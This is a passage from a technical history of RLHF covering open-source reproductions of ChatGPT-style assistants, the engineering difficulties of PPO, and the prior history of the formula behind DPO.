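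The critic later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but the belief that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess. The two sides were closer on investment. The critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to it. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic thought the added money would speed up AI several times more than ordinary investment would, because more of it would go directly into building very advanced AI.

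## How long did open groups take to reproduce an RLHF chat assistant after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within three months, outside developers had published code for RLHF, the process used to train it, and within four they had chatbots that sounded like it. After five months they had a general chatbot trained with RLHF. After seven to eight months they had one trained on a very large set of new human comparisons, and people rated it about equal to ChatGPT. All of this work derived from OpenAI's, because the developers followed its published methods and several also trained on its models' outputs.

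Counting from ChatGPT gives a lag of five months, which makes the open groups look faster than they were. OpenAI had announced InstructGPT ten months before ChatGPT, and measured from that announcement, as is usual, the lag is fifteen months.

### Imitating the outputs

The cheapest way to get a similar chatbot was to train a model on the answers of an existing one. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, did this at Stanford by 13 March, 103 days after ChatGPT's release. They started from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had released in February. They used 175 human-written examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003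 won 89.

Alpaca imitated text-davinci-003 rather than ChatGPT. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, so Alpaca got some of the effects of RLHF indirectly.

Vicuna, released on 30 March, copied ChatGPT. Its developers, from five universities, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. They used GPT-4 to score both models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna received 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) calls this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and notes that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

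In May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues) showed how misleading such scores could be. Seven of its eight authors had already built an imitation chatbot, Koala. The team trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's.

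The researchers then tested factual knowledge with the Natural Questions benchmark, on which ChatGPT scored 31 and the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20. Training LLaMA on general ChatGPT conversations lowered its score to 15, while training it on about 6,000 generated examples of the same kind of question raised its score to 27. Imitation could therefore teach a narrow task but did not transfer ChatGPT's broader knowledge.

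The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT used a list again 83% of the time when asked the same question a second time. In one example, the imitation model explained a reinforcement learning algorithm in the same format and confident tone as ChatGPT, but got everything wrong. Crowdworkers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

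Imitation is also a weak match for RLHF because it uses no preference comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning, and it needs somebody else's finished assistant to copy. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a group with an equally good base model (the model before any assistant training) could easily copy another assistant's manner, so they did not conclude that fine-tuning was useless. They left open whether using the stronger model for RLHF would work better than copying its answers.

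### Public training code

Code for RLHF was public before ChatGPT existed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains TRL, a library that dates from 2020. CarperAI, an offshoot of the open-source group EleutherAI, developed another library, trlX, and had announced plans for an open instruction-following model before ChatGPT came out. Developers lacked code that could handle larger models on affordable hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 70 gigabytes of memory just to load for ordinary training, and more once training starts. PPO also requires additional models and has many details that are easy to get wrong.

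Synced's *Open Source Solution Replicates ChatGPT Training Process* (2023) reported that the developers of Colossal-AI, a system for training large models, had released a version of ChatGPT's training process by 22 February, 84 days after ChatGPT came out. On 29 March they released ColossalChat, which provided code for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO on LLaMA, and included InstructGPT's extra term for preserving what the model had learned from its original training text. The announcement, Synced's *ColossalChat* (2023), claimed results comparable to ChatGPT's, but supported this with a few sample answers and no human evaluation. It also acknowledged that limited computing power and data had reduced performance in some cases.

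Hugging Face published StackLLaMA, a guide to the whole RLHF process using TRL, on 5 April, along with a trained model. Because human feedback is expensive to collect, StackLLaMA used questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, where users vote on answers. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, which focused on making the process faster and cheaper, followed on 12 April, according to Colossal-AI's project notes on GitVerse.

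### Chatbots trained on public comparisons

Stability AI announced StableVicuna as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. The Japanese news site GameMakers (2023) dates the announcement to 28 April, 149 days after ChatGPT's release. StackLLaMA came out three weeks earlier, but it was a demonstration trained on forum answers, so StableVicuna is the stronger candidate for the first general chat assistant. ColossalChat's developers could dispute this, since they had already released a demo and model weights.

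StableVicuna started from Vicuna. Stability AI fine-tuned it further on conversations written by people and by OpenAI's models, fitted a reward model to public preference data, and then ran PPO with trlX. The company gathered no comparisons of its own. By then several sets of human judgements were available:

| Preference data | Who made the judgements | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers choosing between two replies | 160,800 labels |
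| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users, through their votes | 348,718 preferences |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | Volunteers ranking replies | 7,213 preferences used for StableVicuna |
| Stack Exchange | Forum users, through their votes | About 1.04 million comparisons |

StableVicuna's reward model used all the data in this table except Stack Exchange. Two-thirds of its 516,731 preferences therefore came from Reddit votes, which depend partly on when somebody posted an answer and how many people saw it. Stability AI compared StableVicuna with other open chatbots of similar size, but not with ChatGPT. The starting model had already learned to imitate ChatGPT, so StableVicuna's overall performance is little evidence of what reinforcement learning added.

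OpenAssistant was the most ambitious attempt to collect new data without a large company's budget. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, rated messages and ranked alternative replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reported 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The contributors were unrepresentative of users, since 201 of the 226 who answered a survey were men, and a small number of enthusiasts supplied much of the data.

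Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project combined their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, everyone prefers A and B to C, and A beats B by two votes to one. The method accepts the strongest majorities first and discards any that would create a cycle, so the final ranking is always consistent, even when the majority preferences contradict each other.

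In the April paper, Kilcher and colleagues released supervised models and separate reward models, none of them trained with reinforcement learning. They said that an RLHF version of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA was still in development. They compared one of the supervised models, built on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, with the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to developers. Of 7,042 comparisons, 16.4% were ties, and the OpenAssistant model won 48.3% of the rest. This shows that readers liked the answers about equally, but not that the much smaller supervised model knew as much as ChatGPT. A month later, Gudibande's team found this kind of evidence unreliable.

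### Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, with up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, far more than the volunteers could manage and nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had used for its 2022 assistant. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw replies from two versions of the model, and chose the one they preferred. They also rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other.

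Meta used these grades to change the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator saw a clearer difference between the two replies. If the preferred reply scores 1 point higher, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. In Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model scored the preferred reply higher 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated it significantly better, but 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible.

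Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches. Before each round of training, it gathered new ones with its latest models, much as Anthropic had done. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score when a prompt looked risky or the safety score was very low.

Meta produced five successive RLHF versions and added PPO only after the fourth. For the first four, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on those picks. Meta also trained the smaller models on the large model's selected answers. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had learned only from the second version's outputs, so Meta began including the best answers from all earlier versions.

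In the human evaluation, three people judged each pair of answers to about 4,000 prompts. The largest Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, tied on 31.5%, and lost on the remaining 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won 52.6%. Touvron and colleagues point out that the prompts included no coding or reasoning, and that raters agreed less when two models were closely matched, as these were.

The OpenAssistant model's 48.3% is only four points lower, although it was about a sixth of the size and had no reinforcement learning. The two studies used different prompts and raters, so the small gap is better evidence that human win rates are hard to compare than that Meta gained little from its labels. The difference was clearer against open rivals. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won more than 75% of the time against a Vicuna of similar size. Some of that advantage may come from Llama 2 being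 a better base model than the original LLaMA, which Vicuna used.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face showed in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) that a much smaller model could get similar scores without new human labels or reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO, which trains the policy directly on ranked responses, and used GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers instead of human comparisons. Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

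Zephyr came out about five months after the DPO paper of May 2023, around the same time as Xwin-LM, whose developers trained on AI feedback with PPO. Tunstall and colleagues compared the models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers out of 10, and AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003.

| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
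|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | PPO on AI feedback | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| Vicuna | 33 billion | None | 7.12 | 89.0% |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | DPO on AI feedback | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | None | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Not public | RLHF | 7.94 | 89.4% |

Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench than a model ten times its size, but GPT-4 both judged the benchmark and supplied the preferences Zephyr was trained on. Other MT-Bench scores give further reason to be cautious about GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 rated Vicuna, an imitation model trained on outputs from OpenAI's systems, above the largest Llama 2-Chat, whereas Meta's human raters had clearly preferred a smaller Llama 2-Chat to a Vicuna of the same size. The two comparisons used different questions, and MT-Bench's included mathematics and code, but Vicuna's training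 may also have given it an advantage with an OpenAI judge. Zephyr remained much worse than the commercial models at mathematics and code, and the team did not try to make it safe.

*Camels in a Changing Climate* introduced Tülu 2 in November 2023, about six months after DPO. Before any preference training, its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions won 73.9% and 78.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The developers then used DPO on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Tunstall's team had suggested that DPO at that size might be needed to match the best open models.

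These scores are out of date because open and closed assistants have both improved greatly since 2023. In late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are some months behind the best closed ones.

### What set the pace

| Release | Date | Time after ChatGPT | Starting model | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossal-AI's first code | By 22 February 2023 | 84 days | – | Code for RLHF |
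| Alpaca | 13 March 2023 | 103 days | LLaMA | None |
| ColossalChat | 29 March 2023 | 119 days | LLaMA | PPO |
| Vicuna | 30 March 2023 | 120 days | LLaMA | None |
| StackLLaMA | 5 April 2023 | 126 days | LLaMA | PPO |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 12 April 2023 | 133 days | – | Code for RLHF |
| OpenAssistant's first models | April 2023 | Over 4 months | Pythia and LLaMA | Reward models only |
| StableVicuna | 28 April 2023 | 149 days | Vicuna | PPO |
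| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 7 to 8 months | Llama 2 | Best-answer selection, then PPO |
| Zephyr | October 2023 | About 11 months | Mistral 7B | DPO |
| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | Nearly 12 months | Llama 2 | DPO |

The many releases in March and April followed LLaMA. Taori and colleagues said the two obstacles to building such a system on an academic budget were getting a strong base model and getting good instruction data. They could already buy the data from OpenAI, so they lacked only the base model until LLaMA came out, and Alpaca followed within weeks. Zephyr likewise came about a month after Mistral 7B. DPO had been public for four months by then, which suggests that a simpler training method was not enough without a good small model.

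A lack of know-how explains better than a shortage of comparison data why the first open RLHF chatbot took until April. Stability AI said that most developers had left out RLHF because of its complexity. The few who attempted it had often worked on the software for it. Duy Phung, who trained StableVicuna, had helped write trlX, and Leandro von Werra worked on TRL, trlX and Zephyr. Comparison data was already available, since Anthropic had published its own with its 2022 paper. The new OpenAssistant data made up only 1.4% of the preferences used to train StableVicuna's reward model.

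Meta already had its own base model for Llama 2-Chat, so the remaining work was labelling and repeated training, which took several months. Its reward models were still improving as it collected more comparisons, so more labels would probably have helped. Few other groups could afford to collect them. Vicuna's developers had spent $300 on training, whereas Meta used 3.3 million GPU-hours to train the Llama 2 base models alone.

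## What made PPO-based RLHF hard to copy?

In the spring of 2023, two groups published alternatives to PPO and gave its difficulty as a reason. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) complained that PPO keeps four models in memory and has many hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) wrote that tuning PPO requires "niche expertise". Zhao's team worked at Google, mostly at Google DeepMind, so it had plenty of computers and colleagues who knew reinforcement learning. Even so, it did not reimplement OpenAI's summarisation system, but asked people to compare its summaries with ones OpenAI had published.

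Both groups were promoting a simpler method, but researchers who tried to reproduce PPO ran into much the same problems and measured some of them.

### Four models at once

| Model | Job | Usual starting point | Changes during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | Trained on comparisons | No |
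| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Reward model | Yes |

The value model is there because the reward model gives one score for a whole response, while PPO has to decide which tokens to make more likely. After each token, the value model predicts how much reward the rest of the response will bring. PPO then estimates each token's advantage from the changes in that prediction:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

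Here $r_t$ is the reward received at token $t$, and $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$ are the predictions before and after it. If a token raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.05, $\delta_t$ is 0.25. The constant $\lambda$, often 0.95, reduces the credit a token gets for later changes, so a change ten tokens later counts about 60% as much.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, all four models were the same size, so Zhao and colleagues calculated that PPO needed four times as much memory for model weights as their own method. Training requires additional memory. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that full PPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA would take about 220 gigabytes, even with one example at a time. Each of their GPUs had 80 gigabytes, and they too skipped the full version because of its "extreme cost".

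The training steps also have to run in order. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward and reference models evaluate them, and the policy and value model update before the next batch can start. OpenAI's summariser trained on a million responses in batches of 512, so it repeated this cycle nearly 2,000 times.

Santacroce's team solved the memory problem by freezing one base model and training two small sets of additional weights, one for the policy and one for the value model. Switching the additional weights off recovered the reference and reward models, so a single full-sized model could serve as all four. By GPT-4's ratings, the resulting models were better on average than those from supervised training. When the policy and value model shared one set of additional weights, the results were worse than those from supervised training alone.

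### Three attempts to reproduce it

In July 2023, about a year and a half after OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Zheng, Dou and colleagues published the first detailed study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They built a full RLHF process at Fudan University with researchers from ByteDance. They trained English and Chinese models with 7 billion parameters and tested one component of PPO after another, rather than copying a particular OpenAI experiment. They then combined the choices that worked into a version they called PPO-max, which ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing.

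On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, people preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%, and the rest were ties. The gap on helpfulness was smaller, at 44% to 30%. GPT-4 judged that the English model lost to ChatGPT on 24% of harmlessness prompts, down from 45% before PPO. In the paper's introduction, the team calls the result comparable to ChatGPT, but in the evaluation section it acknowledges that the models still lagged behind. The team compared them with ChatGPT only on harmlessness.

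In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published on 24 October 2023, Huang, Liu and von Werra reproduced OpenAI's 2019 work with GPT-2, four years and one month after the original. They ran OpenAI's code beside their own and got nearly identical learning curves on the two style tasks, happy text and vivid description. This shows their program did the same thing as OpenAI's, but they did not ask people to judge the text.

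They did not reproduce the summarisation results. A training run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.21 an hour, so each run cost roughly $3,000. The reward went up, but they struggled to get the copying behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had reported, and the sample summaries showed obvious overfitting.

In March 2024 Huang returned to summarisation with a different group, this time following OpenAI's 2020 paper. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes training on Reddit posts with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four runs at each size. Larger models did better at every stage, as OpenAI had found. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. It also preferred longer summaries, and PPO made summaries longer, but the PPO models still beat the SFT models when the summaries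 were the same length.

The smallest reward models, with 1 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%.

### Details that papers left out

Ziegler and colleagues reported their learning rates, batch sizes and number of training passes, and said they used "default values for the other parameters". Readers had to find those values in the code. Huang, Liu and von Werra went through OpenAI's 2019 code and matched each detail to a line.

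The KL penalty is one example. The 2019 paper gives a formula for the whole response, but the code applies the penalty to each token separately and adds the reward model's score at the last one. Suppose the policy's log-probability for the last token is 0.64 above the reference model's. With β at 0.15, the code's initial value, the penalty is about 0.10, so a score of 0.4 becomes 0.30. A token that has become less probable gets a small bonus. Zheng's team used a coefficient of 0.05 and found a per-token penalty critical for long, stable training. Anthropic had used 0.001 in 2022 and seen no significant effect, so the right strength evidently depends on the rest of the system.

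The end of a response is surprisingly easy to mishandle. Responses in a batch differ in length, so programs pad the shorter ones with a token that training ignores. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers commonly use its end-of-text token instead. Training then also ignores the real end-of-text tokens, and the model never learns to stop. OpenAI's 2019 code avoids this by padding with a token from outside the model's vocabulary.

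The score also has to be read at the right token. In Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, the reward model was trained only on its output at the end-of-text token, and its outputs elsewhere were almost always negative. One summary scored 0.65 at the end-of-text token and −1.83 two tokens earlier. A summary without an end-of-text token has no defined score, so they gave it −1, which also discouraged the policy from rambling. They suspected that OpenAI had done the same in 2020 but had to infer this from the 2019 work, in which text without a full stop in the right place scored −1.

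Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so implementers have to choose one. OpenAI's 2019 code shifts and rescales the reward model's output to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses, both before and after training the reward model. During PPO, the code also whitens the rewards and the advantages. It rescales both to a standard deviation of 1, but subtracts the mean only from the advantages.

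The later studies found that these adjustments mattered less than their number suggests. In the 2024 experiments, whitening the rewards made summaries shorter and less often preferred, but it had little effect on preference when summaries of similar length were compared. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation did not prevent collapse. Normalising them and cutting off extreme values helped, but with a tight limit of ±0.3 the warning signs still rose steadily, suggesting that collapse would come later.

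The value model's starting point seems to matter mainly early in training. The 2019 code initializes the value model's output layer to zero, while OpenAI's 2020 team copied the whole value model from the reward model. Zheng's group got similar final results whether the value model started from the reward model or the SFT model. Training the value model alone before starting PPO made the early updates steadier. The policy's starting point mattered far more, because PPO without prior supervised fine-tuning badly damaged the model's ability to write.

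### An optimiser with two versions

OpenAI's 2019 code used the TensorFlow library, while Huang, Liu and von Werra were working in PyTorch, and the two libraries implement Adam differently. Adam, the standard algorithm for turning errors into changes to a network's weights, divides each change by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant, ε, which prevents division by a number close to zero. The libraries apply ε at different points in the calculation. With the same nominal ε and Adam's usual settings, PyTorch's effective constant is about 30 times smaller on the first step, so its early updates can be much larger.

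Huang, Liu and von Werra fed the same recorded responses and rewards to both versions and compared the policies after two epochs:

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch rewritten to match TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |
| Share of updates clipped by PPO | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Approximate KL divergence from the old policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

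The two versions performed about equally well in the end on the smallest GPT-2, but on the largest, PyTorch's version caused big spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run when the target was 6. A programmer who copied every number in OpenAI's paper correctly could still get these spikes by using PyTorch's version.

### Knowing when to stop

Even with a correct implementation, a team still has to work out which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, is best. In Zheng's experiments with ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss stabilized, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses any better. The policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Better warning signs were longer responses, higher KL divergence, and lower perplexity, which meant that the model had become more certain of each next word. Zheng's team recommended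 monitoring these measures, though they are more useful for detecting a collapse than for choosing between two good checkpoints.

Two of the four smallest models in the 2024 study reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and scored higher on the full RLHF objective, penalty included. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by its reward would have picked one of these, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces.

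Accuracy on held-out comparisons was also not enough to choose a reward model. Zheng's reward models were nearly as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

### Was the knowledge secret?

Most of these details had been public since 2019, when OpenAI released code with its GPT-2 paper:

| Detail | Methods and experiments sections of the 2019 paper | OpenAI's 2019 code | Effect in later tests |
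|---|---|---|---|
| Reward normalisation | Mean 0, variance 1 | Applied before and after reward-model training | Normalising and clipping during PPO delayed collapse |
| KL penalty | Formula for the whole response | Charged on each token | Kept long runs stable |
| Text without a proper ending | Score of −1 | The same | Nobody isolated it |
| Whitening | Not mentioned | Applied to rewards and advantages | Whitened rewards gave shorter summaries |
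| Value model's output layer | Not mentioned | Starts at zero | Nobody isolated it |
| Adam's ε | Names Adam only | TensorFlow's version | PyTorch's version clipped 4.4 times as often |

This knowledge was undocumented more than secret. OpenAI's researchers may not have known about the Adam problem, which appears only when somebody moves the system to another library. Other details were unclear in print but could be checked in the code. For example, OpenAI's 2020 paper gives the spread of a reward model's initial weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the network, but the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and his co-authors call the printed version a typo, but it would agree with the code if OpenAI meant the variance rather than the standard deviation. For a network as wide as the GPT-2 model of 2019, the two readings give standard deviations that differ by a factor of about 36.

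OpenAI's public code was hard to use, however. It supported only the smallest GPT-2 and only offline training. By 2023, some of its data was corrupted or missing, and the program ran on only one type of machine that Amazon rented out. OpenAI kept some things private, including most of what went into ChatGPT, but none of the three reproductions depended on them.

The four-year lag also makes PPO-based RLHF look harder to copy than it was. Few outsiders had a reason to reproduce the 2019 work before ChatGPT, and afterwards open groups had PPO code within three months and a chatbot within five. Yuan's group took its PPO settings from the trlX library and got a working baseline, against which RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48 of 100 human comparisons. The remaining difficulties were mostly ordinary engineering problems: memory use, failed runs and time spent finding bugs that did not stop the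 program from running, as Matthew Rahtz had found with the 2017 system.

Shared libraries now handle much of this work. For example, verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, includes an adjustable KL penalty like OpenAI's. According to a note in the source code, verl's advantage calculation comes from Hugging Face's TRL.

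## Who knew the formula behind DPO before DPO?

PPO searches by trial and error for a policy that has an exact formula. For a prompt $x$, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by the partition function $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

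DPO depends on this formula, but Rafailov and colleagues do not claim to have discovered it. They call it straightforward to derive and cite four earlier papers, two about controlling robots and simulated bodies and two about language models. The earliest appeared in 2007, when the formula was already old.

### Deriving the formula

For a single prompt, the objective is an average over the responses the policy might write:

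$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms under the fraction line add up to $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing them by $Z$ turns them into the probabilities $\pi^*(y)$ and leaves a constant behind:

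$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training cannot change it and can only shrink the divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. If a neural network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.

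### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to $Z\approx2.79$. The new policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03, the logarithm of $Z$. Staying with the reference model would give an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Always giving response C would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39. Setting β to 0.5 halves the penalty for any given departure from the reference model and raises C's probability to 80%.

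Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.18, a change of −1.03 in its logarithm, and C's rose from 0.2 to 0.53, a change of +0.97. These changes differ by 2, the original gap between the two rewards. Recovering the rewards themselves, 0 and 2, also requires adding $\log Z$ to each change. $\log Z$ cannot be computed from the probabilities alone, because adding the same amount to every reward changes neither the policy nor the preferences in the Bradley–Terry model.

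### Physics and control theory

Physicists know the result as the Gibbs variational principle. A system at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimises average energy minus temperature times entropy, and the probability of each state falls exponentially with its energy. Reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature. The usual physical version has no reference model, which is equivalent to treating all states as equally likely beforehand.

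Control theorists added the reference in the 2000s, when Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen developed KL control. In KL control, an agent collects reward but is penalised for departing from some default behaviour, which serves as the reference. Planning several steps ahead normally means finding the best action at every step, which makes the equations nonlinear. With a KL penalty, the best achievable value takes the form $\beta\log Z$, and the equations become linear when written in terms of exponentials of the values, so Todorov called such problems linearly solvable.

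Brian Ziebart and colleagues used the same exponential relationship to infer rewards in 2008. In their method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, they assumed that a person is exponentially more likely to take a path with a higher reward, then looked for the rewards that made the observed paths most probable. Jaques and colleagues point out that this can be seen as KL control with a flat reference. The idea of inferring a reward from behaviour through this formula was 15 years old when DPO appeared, although Ziebart's group used demonstrations rather than comparisons.

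Jaques's group brought KL control to sequence models in 2016. They applied the formula to one token at a time, so $Z$ became a sum over the vocabulary, which is easy to compute. But the reward for a single token then has to include everything that may follow it, which they needed reinforcement learning to estimate.

### Turning the formula into weights

Roboticists found a way to use the formula without calculating $Z$. In reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published in 2007, the agent tries some actions and then learns to imitate them, weighting each one by $e^{\text{return}/\beta}$, where the return is the total reward that followed. In the example above, responses sampled from the reference model would get weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and a model trained to imitate enough of them would end up with the new probabilities in the table. Relative entropy policy search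 (REPS), which Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altun published in 2010, leads to similar weights. It limits how far the policy may move in one update and calculates β from that limit.

Reward-weighted regression worked poorly with neural networks. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, improved it by reusing old experience and subtracting the expected return before taking the exponential. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method scored 5,067, compared with 181 for the original 2007 method and 1,161 for PPO. They had to cap the exponential weights because some were too large. Their derivation includes a separate $Z$ for each state, but they left it out of the training weights. If the policy is flexible enough, omitting $Z$ changes how much each state counts in training but not which policy is best.

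DPO came partly out of this work. According to the DPO paper's contribution notes, Archit Sharma started the team's discussion of weighted regression as a replacement for PPO and wrote an early analysis connecting it with DPO. Rafael Rafailov derived the DPO objective. The formula in DPO therefore came from earlier work, which the paper cites.

### Preferences and relative entropy in 2016

Seven years before DPO, researchers at TU Darmstadt had already combined preference comparisons with this kind of update. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated four steps:

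1. Estimate a utility, a weighted sum of features, from comparisons of whole runs.
2. Improve the policy with a version of REPS.
3. Produce ten new runs with the improved policy.
4. Request one new comparison.

The second step used the formula. With $q$ for the previous policy's distribution over states and actions, $Q$ for the estimated total utility after an action and $V$ for a baseline that depends only on the state, the new distribution is

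$$p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\; q(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ plays the part of β. They then fitted a policy to these probabilities by weighted imitation, much as Peng's group did later.

Wirth and his co-authors even included the Bradley-Terry logistic function of the utility difference in their preference model, but they gave it little influence. With ten comparisons, its weight was 0.1, while a stricter term that only checked whether the utility ranked the pair correctly had a weight of 0.9. They also first defined the goal as a policy that makes preferred runs more probable and rejected runs less probable, which is close to what a direct preference objective does.

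But they used the comparisons to determine the utility, then used the utility to improve the policy in a separate stage of reinforcement learning, rather than training the policy on the comparisons directly. Their reference was the previous policy, so it changed with every update, whereas the reference model in RLHF stays fixed. They tested the method with simulated preferences based on the true total reward. The DPO paper does not cite this work, so there is no sign that it influenced DPO.

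### Why Z(x) was an obstacle for language models

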